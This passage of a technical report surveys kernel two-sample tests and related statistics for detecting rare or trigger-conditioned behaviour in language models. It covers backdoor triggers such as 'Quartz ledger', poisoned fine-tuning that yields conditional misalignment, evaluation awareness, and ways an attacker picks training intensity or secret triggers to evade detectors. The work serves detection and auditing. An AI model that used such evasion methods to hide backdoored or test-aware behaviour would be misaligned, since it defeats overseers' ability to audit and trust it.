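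Now suppose the tester has a checker (a program, a classifier or a human reader) that recognises the behaviour without error. If the reference model never shows the behaviour, a single case in the candidate's outputs proves that the models differ. The probability that n outputs contain no case is (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nε). To bring this below η, the tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε outputs. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one case, η is 0.05 and ln 20 is about 3, so the tester needs about 300 outputs at ε = 0.01 and about 3,000 at ε = 0.001.

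The kernel test needs so many more because it averages over pairs. Among n candidate outputs, about nε are odd, so about (nε)² ordered pairs consist of two odd outputs. Chance similarities among all n² pairs add up to a fluctuation of order n. The odd pairs stand out only if (nε)² is well above n, so the number of odd outputs must be well above √n. With 54,000 outputs and ε = 0.01, about 540 are odd. The kernel test therefore needs hundreds of examples to detect a behaviour that the checker can establish with one.

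Any test needs at least on the order of 1/ε outputs from the candidate, even with unlimited outputs from the reference model. Cai and Wu (2012) prove this in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*. The candidate's n outputs include no odd ones with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. When that happens, they are an ordinary sample from Q, and a test of level α rejects with probability at most α. The test's power is therefore at most 1 − (1 − α)(1 − ε)ⁿ. At level 0.05, 95 per cent power against ε = 0.01 takes at least 293 outputs, so the checker's 300 is close to the minimum.

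### What happens when the reference also shows the behaviour

The checker's advantage depends on the reference model never producing the odd outputs. Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal (2024), in *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application*, work out what happens when it sometimes does. They wanted to detect a few diseased cells among many healthy ones in a blood sample. Let D be the chi-squared distance of R from Q, which is the average of (r/q − 1)² over the reference model's outputs, where r and q are the densities of R and Q. If Q and R overlap so that D is finite, even a tester who knows both distributions exactly can only detect fractions down to the order of 1/√(nD), so detecting a fraction ε requires a sample of order 1/(ε²D). If R puts a fixed share of its probability where Q has none, the required sample falls to the order of 1/ε.

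This also limits how much the choice of kernel can help. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared MMD(R, Q) is at most D√E[kc²], where kc is the centred kernel from the noise formula. With any kernel, the tester therefore needs at least 8.5/(ε²D) outputs per model for the squared MMD to reach three standard deviations. Suppose the odd outputs come from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the reference model's outputs, and have the same proportions within that group as the reference model's outputs do. Then D is 99, and the minimum is about 860 outputs at ε = 0.01 and 86,000 at ε = 0.001. The best kernel needs far fewer outputs than the 54,000 and 5.4 million in the earlier example, but the number still grows a hundredfold when ε falls tenfold.

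False alarms from the checker have the same effect. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal outputs, the tester has to compare the rate of flags in the two samples. For the difference to reach three standard deviations, the tester then needs about 2,700 outputs per model at ε = 0.01, and 190,000 instead of 3,000 at ε = 0.001. The reference model can have some chance of showing the behaviour, as any language model that samples from its full vocabulary does, provided the behaviour is too improbable to appear in a sample of the size the tester collects.

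Gaucher and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations. The normal points formed a round cluster in a square, and the contaminating points formed a second cluster at one of three distances from the first. Their density-ratio test uses labelled examples of both clusters to learn where contaminating points are relatively most common, and gives those regions the most weight. The smallest contaminating fraction it could detect fell as n^(−0.97) when the clusters were furthest apart, close to the ideal rate of 1/n, and as n^(−0.65) when they were closest together. The MMD test had no labelled examples of the contamination, and its smallest detectable fraction fell as n^(−0.5), the rate that the mixture identity gives for the full estimator. The MMD test did better than the density-ratio test when the clusters overlapped heavily and the samples were small.

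### A repeated string

A kernel test can easily detect a rare behaviour that always produces the same string. Suppose the reference model's answers are so long and varied that none repeats, while the candidate gives one fixed string in a fraction ε of its answers. Under the one-hot (exact-match) kernel, the only matches are between copies of that string. If the candidate's sample contains six copies and the reference sample none, a random shuffle puts all six in the same sample with probability about 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03, so the permutation test rejects at level 0.05. To have a 95 per cent chance of six copies, the tester needs about 10.5/ε outputs from each model, which is 1,050 at ε = 0.01 and 10,500 at ε = 0.001.

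The mixture identity still holds here, and at ε = 0.01 the squared MMD is only about 0.0001. The test still detects the difference because ordinary outputs never match each other, so there is almost no noise.

This advantage disappears quickly if the odd outputs vary. If the candidate expresses the odd behaviour in 10,000 equally likely wordings, then at ε = 0.01 the tester needs about 43,000 outputs per model to collect enough matching pairs, nearly as many as the smooth kernel needed. With a million wordings, the tester needs 430,000, and if the candidate never words the behaviour the same way twice, the one-hot kernel can't detect it. A narrow Gaussian kernel on sentence embeddings is a possible compromise. It can treat the variants as similar if they lie close together, and it adds little noise if ordinary outputs are far apart.

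### Counting extremes

A tester often has no checker for the behaviour but does have a score that should tend to be high for odd outputs, such as how improbable each output is under the reference model. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study a simple version of this problem with n scores, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The mean is 0 for ordinary outputs and μ for odd ones, which make up a fraction ε of the outputs if there are any.

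Donoho and Jin focus mainly on fractions below 1/√n, where the odd scores are too few to affect any sum over the whole sample. They prove that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values by adding their logarithms, fails in this range as n grows, unless μ is larger than √(2 log n). An MMD test with a fixed kernel also fails there, because nε² goes to zero.

Their alternative is to count extreme scores. It develops a suggestion by the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist proud of finding 11 results significant at the 5 per cent level. The psychologist had run 250 tests, so chance alone would have produced 12.5. Tukey proposed judging the whole collection by whether the number of significant results exceeds what chance would produce, and called this "higher criticism". Donoho and Jin make the comparison at many significance levels and keep the largest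 excess:

HC = max over t of √n (F(t) − t)/√(t(1 − t))

Each output's p-value is the probability that a reference output scores at least as high, and F(t) is the fraction of the candidate's outputs with a p-value of t or less. If P = Q, F(t) should be about t. The denominator converts any excess over t into standard deviations.

In one of Donoho and Jin's simulations, 1,000 of a million scores had a mean of 2.04 instead of 0. This raises the overall average by only two of its standard deviations. Above a cutoff of 4.07, however, the tester expects 23 normal scores and another 21 odd ones, an excess of 4.3 standard deviations. A cutoff at 2.04, in the middle of the odd scores, gives an excess of only 3.5, because about 21,000 normal scores also lie above it. Donoho and Jin show that when μ is small, the most informative cutoff is near 2μ. Only a small fraction of the odd scores lie that far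 out, but an even smaller fraction of the normal ones do. A tester who searches over cutoffs doesn't have to know μ or ε, but needs a stricter threshold for rejection than with a single cutoff.

The advantage grows as the behaviour gets rarer. With 100 odd scores in a million and μ = 4, the average rises by only 0.4 standard errors, which is too little to detect. But above a cutoff of 4.5, there are about 31 odd scores and 3 normal ones.

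Donoho and Jin also find the limit for all tests of this kind of mixture. They write ε as n^(−β) and μ as √(2r log n), so a larger β means a rarer behaviour and a larger r a stronger one. As n grows, every test fails if r is below a boundary:

- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary. A test that uses only the highest score also does this when β is at least 3/4, but it needs a stronger signal when the behaviour is less rare. If 100 of a million scores are odd, β is 2/3 and the boundary is at a μ of about 2.15. This result holds in the limit as the number of scores grows, and Donoho and Jin warn that the number of samples needed close to the boundary can be enormous. Cai and Wu extend the result to odd scores with many other distributions.

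Higher criticism needs a score on which the rare outputs are extreme, and for text such a score can be hard to find. If the score is probability under the reference model, a fluent instruction with its meaning reversed may score no lower than many normal outputs. The theory is also weaker for several scores at once, since it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to give optimal tests for multivariate data (*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, 2021).

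### Comparing word counts

In *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, Donoho and Kipnis (2020) apply the method to text by counting how often each word occurs in two collections. If the collections are the same size and come from the same source, each occurrence of a word is equally likely to be in either one, so a binomial test gives a p-value for every word. Higher criticism then combines the p-values. The test suits cases where a few words differ in frequency and nobody knows in advance which ones, as when two authors have slightly different habits. "Rare" here means that few words differ, whereas a rare behaviour is one that occurs in few outputs, but the two often occur together.

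When all words are common enough, Donoho and Kipnis find that the boundary for r, the squared size of each change relative to the sampling noise, is twice as high as it would be if the tester knew the first collection's true frequencies. The difference is greater for words with very low counts. A tester who knows the true frequencies can in theory detect a change in such words at any positive r, while one who has only two samples of equal size can detect it only when r is above a boundary. It is therefore worth collecting far more outputs from the reference model than from the candidate when reference outputs are easy to collect.

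A change of this kind happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained about the model's manner, and when staff investigated, they included "goblin" in their check at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times. The cause was a training reward that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality but unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. That personality later accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses and 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin".

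Suppose, for illustration, that one response in 10,000 contained the word before the change and 2.75 in 10,000 did afterwards.

- A tester who already suspects the word needs about 110,000 responses from each version for the difference to reach three standard deviations.
- A tester who checks 50,000 words without suspecting any of them needs a p-value below one in a million for a single word, to allow for the number of words. With 400,000 responses from each version, the expected counts are 40 and 110, and the p-value is about 10⁻⁸.
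- A smooth kernel with the same signal and noise as in the earlier example needs about 180 million responses from each version, since the extra goblins appear in only 0.0175 per cent of responses.

Counting words thus saves much more than listing them in advance does. Counting works here because the behaviour always involves the same word. It would not detect a new habit of giving bad advice in ordinary vocabulary.

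### Tests that tolerate odd outputs

Some statisticians instead want a test to ignore a few odd samples. Liu and Briol (2024) start from the common complaint that all statistical models are wrong, so a test of whether data fit a model will always reject the model once the sample is large enough. They argue that the useful question is whether the model is good enough for its purpose, and show that existing kernel tests of fit are not robust to mild departures from the model.

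Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, build a two-sample test that tolerates a chosen number of bad samples. The tester specifies the largest number r of outputs that might be corrupt, without knowing which ones. The test computes the estimated MMD (the distance, not its square) and the usual permutation threshold, and rejects only if the estimate exceeds

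permutation threshold + 2r√(2K)/n

where K is the largest value of the kernel and n is the size of the smaller sample. Replacing one output moves the estimated distance by at most √(2K)/n. Replacing r of them can therefore raise the real estimate by r times this amount and lower the threshold by as much, which is why the margin contains a factor of 2. The false-alarm rate stays at or below α even if an adversary chooses the replacements.

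The mixture identity shows how common a behaviour must be for such a test to detect it. With a Gaussian kernel, for which K = 1, and r equal to 1 per cent of n, the margin is 0.028. A behaviour with a squared MMD(R, Q) of 0.5 adds 0.71ε to the distance, so it must occur in more than 4 per cent of outputs before the test can detect it reliably, however large the sample. Even a behaviour as different from normal outputs as the kernel allows must occur in more than 2 per cent. With a large enough sample, the ordinary test would detect either behaviour at any frequency.

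When r is small, a robust test loses little sensitivity. Schrab and Kim prove that the smallest MMD their test can reliably detect is of order 1/√n or r/n, whichever is larger, and that no test with the same tolerance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A tester can therefore allow for about √n corrupt outputs without worsening the rate. With 10,000 outputs per model, that is 100 outputs, or 1 per cent. This is because, by the mixture identity, an ordinary MMD test is already insensitive to behaviour that appears in far fewer than √n of the n outputs.

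In one experiment, Schrab and Kim took two samples of 1,000 film reviews and replaced some reviews in one sample with random word counts, in which each of 3,330 words appeared 19 times on average. The ordinary MMD test rejected every time once some reviews had been replaced. Robust tests set to tolerate 100, 200 or 300 replacements kept their false-alarm rate below 0.05 up to their set limits. Above those limits, their rejection rate rose quickly to 1, though in some experiments only once the number of replacements was well past the limit, because the tests allow for the worst possible corruption.

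Tolerating odd outputs makes sense when they come from data collection. An API may return an error message in place of an answer, cut off a long completion or send some requests to the wrong model, and none of these faults reflects the candidate's own behaviour. Tolerance also makes sense when a developer only wants to know whether two versions are broadly interchangeable. If some outputs are labelled with the wrong model, another option is to calculate the range in which the true MMD must lie, given the fraction of mislabelled samples. Nafshi and Makar (2023) take this approach in *Partial identification of kernel based two sample tests with mismeasured data*, and show that mislabelling makes the usual estimate unreliable.

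Tolerating a small share of unusual outputs is the wrong aim when a single output can do serious harm. A model that answers a million requests a day and gives dangerous instructions in one answer out of 10,000 does so 100 times a day, and a robust test that tolerates 1 per cent faulty data will almost always pass it. Rarity alone doesn't allow a kernel test to distinguish an error message from a dangerous answer, so a tester who wants protection from faulty data has to remove the faults before testing rather than allow for them in the threshold.

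## What can a test find when the trigger is rare or absent in the test prompts?

A trigger-conditioned behaviour appears only on prompts with a particular feature, so a tester's chance of seeing it depends on the prompts they send. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with "The answer is Lima", even if the user suggests Quito. On a fraction of the training examples, an attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. The trained model repeats the user's mistake when the phrase is present and otherwise gives its usual answer. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor.

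### When no test prompt contains the trigger

The test compares joint distributions of prompts and completions. The pair (x, y) has probability π(x)P(y | x) under the candidate and π(x)Q(y | x) under the reference. Suppose the two models differ only on prompts that contain the trigger, and π gives those prompts probability zero. For every other prompt, P(y | x) equals Q(y | x), so the joint probabilities are equal for every pair. The null hypothesis that the joint distributions are equal is then true, even though the models differ.

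If the models differ only when the trigger is present and no test prompt contains it, the candidate's sample has the same distribution as a second sample from the reference model. Every test then has power equal to its level, so a test at level 0.05 flags the candidate at most 5 per cent of the time. Using a characteristic kernel, a learned kernel or a million more completions makes no difference, so the tester has to change the prompts.

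A trigger can be an ordinary topic rather than a secret phrase. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. They sampled 100 answers to each of several pairs of questions. The message "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" produced no misaligned answers, but "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" produced them 8.7 per cent of the time. A tester who could recognise such answers would need about 33 replies to the fishing message for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Finding none in 100 replies to the road-trip message is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

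Signs that a model is being tested can act as a trigger. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's automated audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts.

### One affected prompt among many

If one of the test prompts does contain the trigger, the difference can still be diluted by the other prompts. With a kernel that compares only completions of the same prompt, the squared MMD is Σ π(x)² D(x), where π(x) is the probability of prompt x and D(x) is the squared MMD between the two models' completions of it. If there are m equally likely prompts and the models differ on only one of them, by D, the total is D/m². If they differed by D on every prompt, the total would be D/m, so one factor of 1/m is only a matter of scale. The other is dilution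 by the m − 1 prompts on which the models don't differ.

To see what the dilution costs, let the tester collect r completions of every prompt from each model. By the noise formula, the estimate on a single prompt has standard deviation √(8v)/r, where v is the average squared centred kernel for that prompt. Assume that v is the same for all prompts. The average of the m estimates then has

- expected value D/m
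- standard deviation √(8v)/(r√m)

The difference is therefore rD/√(8vm) standard deviations when the test averages over all m prompts, and rD/√(8v) when it uses only the affected prompt. To match the single-prompt test, the averaging test needs √m times as many completions of every prompt, which is 5 times as many for 25 prompts and 100 times as many for 10,000.

The tester can instead run a separate test on each prompt. As with a grid of bandwidths, each of the m tests then has to use a stricter level, here 0.05/m. This is the Bonferroni correction, which Gao and colleagues used to combine results from three sets of prompts. With this correction, the number of completions needed grows slowly, no faster than log m, because when the models are the same, the probability of a large estimate falls roughly exponentially with its size.

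The table shows how many completions per prompt a test needs for 90 per cent power, as a multiple of the number needed by a tester who knows which prompt is affected. It covers two extremes. The noise on each prompt is close to normally distributed for long texts, because they vary in many independent ways, and has a heavier tail for yes-or-no answers, because they vary in only one.

| Method | Type of completion | 25 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
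|---|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | Long text | 5 | 100 |
| Average over prompts | Yes or no | 2.7 | 40 |
| Separate tests | Long text | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Separate tests | Yes or no | 1.8 | 3.3 |

Averaging is therefore tolerable with 25 prompts but very wasteful with 10,000 if only one prompt is affected. It works much better when a change affects many prompts. If s of the m prompts differ by the same amount, the averaging test on long text needs √m/s times as many completions per prompt as a test on one affected prompt, or a fifth as many when all 25 prompts are affected. Compressing a model or watermarking its output tends to affect every prompt, so averaging suits the changes that Gao and colleagues mainly set out to find. Individual prompts can also show a different trend from the average. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed different amounts of insecure code into a model's training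 data, average misalignment under a coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

Testing each prompt separately may be unable to detect any difference when there are few completions per prompt. Ten completions from each model can be split into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways. Swapping the two groups gives the same estimate, so even if the models give completely different answers, the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.000011. With 10,000 prompts, each test needs a p-value of 0.000005 or less to reject, which requires at least eleven completions from each model.

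### When the trigger turns up occasionally

Separate tests also help when the trigger appears in a small fraction ε of the prompts that a tester draws. In the previous section, a kernel test needed about 5.4 million outputs per model to detect a distinctive behaviour in one output out of 1,000, while a perfect checker needed 3,000. If the behaviour depends on the prompt, a tester with no checker can come much closer to 3,000, because a prompt that contains the trigger keeps producing the behaviour when it is repeated.

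Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, and the candidate always gives one answer to those prompts while the reference always gives another. A sample of 3,000 prompts has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one trigger. If each prompt is tested separately, a test must reach a p-value of 0.05/3,000, or about 0.000017. Ten completions per prompt from each model are enough for that, or 30,000 per model in total. If the triggered answers vary more, the tester needs more completions per prompt but the same number of prompts.

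The test needs repeated prompts because the kernel is zero for any two completions of different prompts. If a tester draws 250 prompts at random from a pool of 10,000 and sends each one once, only about three pairs of completions from the same model will share a prompt. With a large pool, the tester should draw a prompt, send it several times to both models, and shuffle the model labels only among completions of that prompt.

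### Limits on estimating the risk

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks whether cleverer testing could make up for a missing trigger. The tester wants to estimate how much harm a model will do after release. A test prompt contains the trigger with probability at most ε, and a real user's prompt contains it with probability at least δ, where δ > ε. The tester scores harm from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in average harm between prompts with and without the trigger. Without the trigger, the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one.

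For a tester who draws n prompts at random from the test distribution, Srivastava proves that the expected error of any estimate, for at least one of the two models, is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ⁿ

The factor (1 − ε)ⁿ is the probability that none of the n prompts contains the trigger. When that happens, the safe and unsafe models produce the same outputs, so the tester can do no better than guess a value between their two risks. A slightly more careful argument doubles the bound to (δL/2)(1 − ε)ⁿ.

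For example, suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt out of 10,000 but in 20 per cent of real prompts, and always causes the maximum harm. After 1,000 test prompts, the probability that the tester has seen no trigger is 0.90. The unsafe model has an excess risk of 0.2, so by the doubled bound the tester's expected error is at least 0.09 for one of the models. The theorem rules out a reliable estimate when n is well below 1/ε. It doesn't rule out detection with several times 1/ε prompts, where the ln(1/η)/ε count from the previous section applies.

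A second theorem covers a tester who can choose each prompt freely after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava's construction assigns every possible prompt a random number between 0 and 1, and the prompts with numbers below ε are triggers. Any prompt the tester chooses then has probability ε of being a trigger, whatever the earlier answers were. With n prompts, the chance of finding a trigger is at most nε, and the worst-case expected error is at least (εL/4)(1 − nε).

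This bound has ε where the first had δ. Because the triggers are scattered at random, they are on average no more common among real prompts than among test prompts, so the theorem shows only that a small risk can go undetected. Real triggers also tend to have some structure. The model trained on fish recipes misbehaved on questions about seafood dinners and the maritime industry, so a tester who had found one such question could try related ones next.

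Srivastava uses cryptography to hide a large risk from a tester who chooses prompts freely. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger if a secret function turns the second part into the first. Someone with a key can make every real input a trigger, so δ is 1, while a random input is a trigger with negligible probability. No tester with a realistic amount of computing time can tell this model from a safe one by its outputs. The proof assumes that certain one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse without a key) exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the tester can't compute the secret function, since otherwise they could build triggers.

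A simpler construction leads to much the same conclusion without cryptographic assumptions. If the trigger is a random 128-bit password, a tester has to guess it, and each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Testing outputs alone therefore can't rule out a backdoor with a well-chosen secret trigger.

The fourth result assumes the tester has a probe, a program that detects from the model's internal state whether the trigger is active. If the probe correctly identifies active triggers with probability α₁ and inactive ones with probability α₀, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. Srivastava states that about (18/(γ²e²)) ln(12/η) samples from each of the test and real distributions are enough to estimate the risk to within e, with failure probability η.

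The proof of that figure contains an error, because the formula it uses to correct the measured harm for the probe's mistakes is biased. If every output has harm 1, α₀ is 0.9 and α₁ is 0.8, the formula returns 1.14 on average rather than 1. But the correction for how often the trigger occurs is sound. With α₀ and α₁ both 0.9, about 1,150 real prompts are enough to estimate the trigger's frequency to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

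The comparison with black-box testing is also uneven, because the white-box tester has a sample of real prompts and the black-box tester does not. A black-box tester who had such a sample and could score each output for harm would need only about 740 prompts to estimate the risk to within 0.05. A probe is most useful when harm is difficult to score, but the tester has to know the probe's accuracy in advance, which is hard to measure for a trigger nobody has found.

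### Limits on detecting any backdoor

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies a different problem, in which a detector receives a trained model and some clean data, but no reference model, and must decide whether an attacker replaced part of the training data. The false-alarm rate and the miss rate count equally toward the error, so random guessing has an error of 1/2.

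Their main theorem assumes the detector has access to the whole training set and the exact clean distribution, which is more than it would have in practice. If the number of possible training examples is infinite, for every detector there is a clean distribution and an attack against which it does no better than chance. This holds even if the total variation distance between the clean and poisoned examples is 0.999.

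A version of the replay argument from the first section shows how this can happen. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of K possibilities, and poisoned examples come from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. Until some example appears twice, a poisoned training set looks like a clean one, and repeats become likely only after about √(K/1,000) examples. The theorem's bound for finite K grows at the same rate. For an error of 0.1, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a detector would need at least 10⁹⁴² training examples for MNIST's small greyscale digits, but only about ten for a simple table of iris measurements. By the same formula, it would need about 10¹²⁶ for 50-token texts from the Llama 3 vocabulary.

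They also prove that detection is possible when K is small. With ten possible examples, a tenth of the data poisoned and a permitted error of 0.1, their bound guarantees that a detector exists if there are about 26,500 training examples.

The impossibility theorem rules out a single detector that works against every attack on every kind of data. It does not rule out detectors that assume something about the attack, and Pichler and colleagues point out that some of these succeed. It also does not cover a tester who has a trusted reference model and can send both models the same prompts, though that tester still has to find a prompt on which the models differ.

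In one of their examples, the detector reduces each training point to a single number and checks whether these numbers have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the reduction can move the poisoned points so that the trained classifier changes but the distribution of the numbers stays the same. With 150 training points, half of them open to poisoning, the detector's p-value was 0.24, so it did not detect the poisoning. Similarly, an attacker who knew that a tester used the Hamming kernel could train a model to change how tokens occur together while keeping each token's frequency at each position the same.

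### Side effects on ordinary prompts

All the arguments about a missing trigger assume that the candidate matches the reference on other prompts. Training often breaks this assumption because the same weights produce the answers to all prompts. A model with a backdoor may therefore differ slightly from the reference even on ordinary questions, and a two-sample test may flag it even if no test prompt contains the trigger. This side effect would probably be spread over many prompts, and averaging works best on differences of that kind.

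There is some evidence that a test can detect a change in a model even when the test prompts are unrelated to that change. Gao and colleagues could detect that a model had been fine-tuned on code by testing only its continuations of Wikipedia articles. That was ordinary fine-tuning, though, with no attempt to hide the change.

Someone who plants a backdoor usually tries to keep ordinary behaviour the same. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a typical training set, with 400 harmful requests that contain the trigger and 400 that don't. The model learns to comply with the first group and refuse the second. The second group teaches the model to wait for the trigger and also reinforces the normal answer whenever the trigger is missing. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes some earlier attacks that go further and penalise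 any difference between the new model's output scores and those of a clean model.

In experiments, deliberately adding a backdoor to a model often has little effect on its ordinary performance. In the "Quartz ledger" experiments, accuracy without the trigger stayed at about 88 per cent. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that write by filling in hidden tokens, further training with the identified trigger cut the attack's average success rate from 95 to 1 per cent and largely preserved ordinary performance. This suggests that the triggered behaviour is fairly separate from the models' other behaviour.

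Unplanned conditional behaviour can be just as well hidden. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers to standard questions were misaligned, even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code. The rate was 25 per cent when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. The model trained on fish recipes also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers.

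These measurements are strong evidence that the models don't show the harmful behaviour on ordinary prompts, but weak evidence that their behaviour there is otherwise unchanged. Accuracy and misalignment rates can stay the same while a model changes its vocabulary, the length of its answers or the probabilities of its next tokens, and a two-sample test could detect any of these changes. A model that has just trained on thousands of recipes may well have picked up some habits of style.

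How hard the attacker trains the model probably matters too. Yan and colleagues planted backdoors in text classifiers at three intensities:

- Moderate training poisoned 3 per cent of the data and stopped once the trigger worked 70 per cent of the time.
- Conservative training poisoned 0.5 per cent, used half the learning rate and stopped at the same point.
- Aggressive training poisoned 3 per cent, used five times the moderate learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data.

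In the main experiments, the backdoored models' accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within about two percentage points of a clean model's. Detection rates varied much more with the intensity of training. One detector was a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models from summary statistics of their weights. On Llama 3.2 1B, it caught 77 per cent of the moderately trained backdoors, 17 per cent of the conservative ones and 7 per cent of the aggressive ones. The other detectors searched for a string that would act as a trigger, and the attacker could often defeat them too by changing the training intensity.

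None of these detectors compared outputs with those of a reference model, so the figures don't carry over directly to a two-sample test. Aggressive training moved the weights much further from the clean model than the other settings did, and the weight classifier failed because it had never seen models like these. A two-sample test doesn't need examples of backdoored models, so the larger change should, if anything, be easier for it to detect. Conservative training changes the model less and should leave smaller side effects, so an attacker who expected a two-sample test would choose it. The attacker would lose little effectiveness, since the trigger still worked at least 70 per cent of the time.

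### Why a flag can't identify a backdoor

If side effects do lead to a flag, the tester knows that the candidate has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous. A second version could behave exactly like a harmless update except when a secret trigger is present. If no test prompt contains the trigger, both versions have the same joint distribution P, so any test flags them equally often, and no further analysis of the outputs can separate them.

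Such a flag may therefore add no information about backdoors. If one update in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and the test flags 90 per cent of both backdoored and harmless updates, then one flagged update in 1,000 contains a backdoor, the same proportion as before the test. The flag is informative only if backdoored updates shift ordinary behaviour more often than harmless ones do, and an attacker has a strong reason to prevent that.

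A flag often has a harmless cause. *KBF* (2026), which presents another way to audit models behind an API, notes that the test of Gao and colleagues is sensitive to changes in how a provider deploys a model. A tester could try to exclude harmless differences by repeating the declared update and using the resulting model as the reference. But two training runs on the same data usually produce slightly different models, so a sensitive test may flag even an honest update.

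To judge whether a change is acceptable, the tester needs to know what the update was supposed to change. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), the reviewer receives a few sentences describing the intended change and a summary of how the weights actually changed. Even a small, targeted change may be exactly what was intended.

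## What have kernel tests detected in experiments on language models?

Researchers can measure a test's power by deliberately changing a model and running the test many times against that known difference. Gao and colleagues did this on the largest scale, with about a million stored completions. All the experiments described here used models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. Nearly all the changes researchers have tested are broad and shallow, meaning they shift word choice in almost every answer.

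### Compression and watermarks

The main experiment compared a reference, a model's published weights at 32-bit precision, with a candidate, the same model after one of four changes. Three changes rounded the weights to 16, 8 or 4 bits, a form of compression called quantisation. The fourth added a watermark, which raises the scores of some tokens at each step.

Each test used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a 100-character Wikipedia passage in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. The models wrote up to 50 tokens at temperature 1, which leaves their sampling probabilities unchanged. A sample of 250 completions from each model meant an average of ten per prompt. Gao and colleagues ran each test 100 times at significance level 0.05 and repeated this with ten different sets of prompts.

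The main experiment compared five statistics: MMD estimates with the Hamming, all-substrings and one-hot kernels, and two older statistics that compare how often each exact completion occurs in the two samples. The Hamming kernel did best, with a median power of 77.4 per cent across the changes. The table shows its power for each model, including three that were not in the main experiment.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
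|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

Results varied widely around the median. The test almost always detected 8-bit rounding in Llama 3 70B, but its rejection rate for Llama 3.1 8B was barely above its false-alarm rate. A test that works on one model may therefore not work on a closely related one.

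The choice of prompts mattered just as much. In one comparison, the test detected 8-bit rounding every time when the prompts were all in French or all in Spanish, but only 11 per cent of the time when they were all in English.

Using more prompts also raised the power, as long as the tester still collected ten completions for each. The formula for averaging predicts this increase when a change affects every prompt.

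The watermark's choice of favoured tokens depends on the previous token. In principle, this makes it a difference in pairs of tokens, which the Hamming kernel can't detect. But when a prompt makes the previous token predictable, the watermark repeatedly favours the same next tokens. This changes the frequencies of single tokens too, which is probably why the test detected it.

Gao and colleagues also varied the length of the completions from 1 to 50 tokens. The statistics that rely on exact repeats gained a little power up to about five tokens, then lost most of their power because longer texts seldom repeat. The Hamming and all-substrings kernels kept much more of their power. The kernel based on Levenshtein distance, which is close to an exact-match kernel on long texts, had power between 0.11 and 0.19 in eight of nine comparisons.

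Exact matching works better on predictable outputs. The one-hot kernel detected 4-bit rounding 77 per cent of the time on coding problems and about 5 per cent of the time on Wikipedia passages. *AgentProv* (2026) applies an exact-match kernel to even simpler outputs, an AI agent's choices from a fixed list of tools, where repeats are common.

When Gao and colleagues compared texts character by character instead of token by token, power fell. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.62 against the watermark, 0.38 against 4-bit rounding and 0.30 against 8-bit rounding. With 50 completions per prompt instead of ten, power rose to 1.00, 1.00 and 0.96. The noise formula predicts an increase of about this size, because a power of 0.30 corresponds to a signal of about 1.1 standard deviations, and five times as many completions raise that to 5.6.

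Collecting more completions from the reference model alone helped much less. With the candidate's sample fixed at 250 completions, increasing the reference sample from 250 to 10,000 raised power only slightly. This is consistent with the limit derived earlier, that even an unlimited reference sample can at most halve the noise.

### The puzzle of 16-bit rounding

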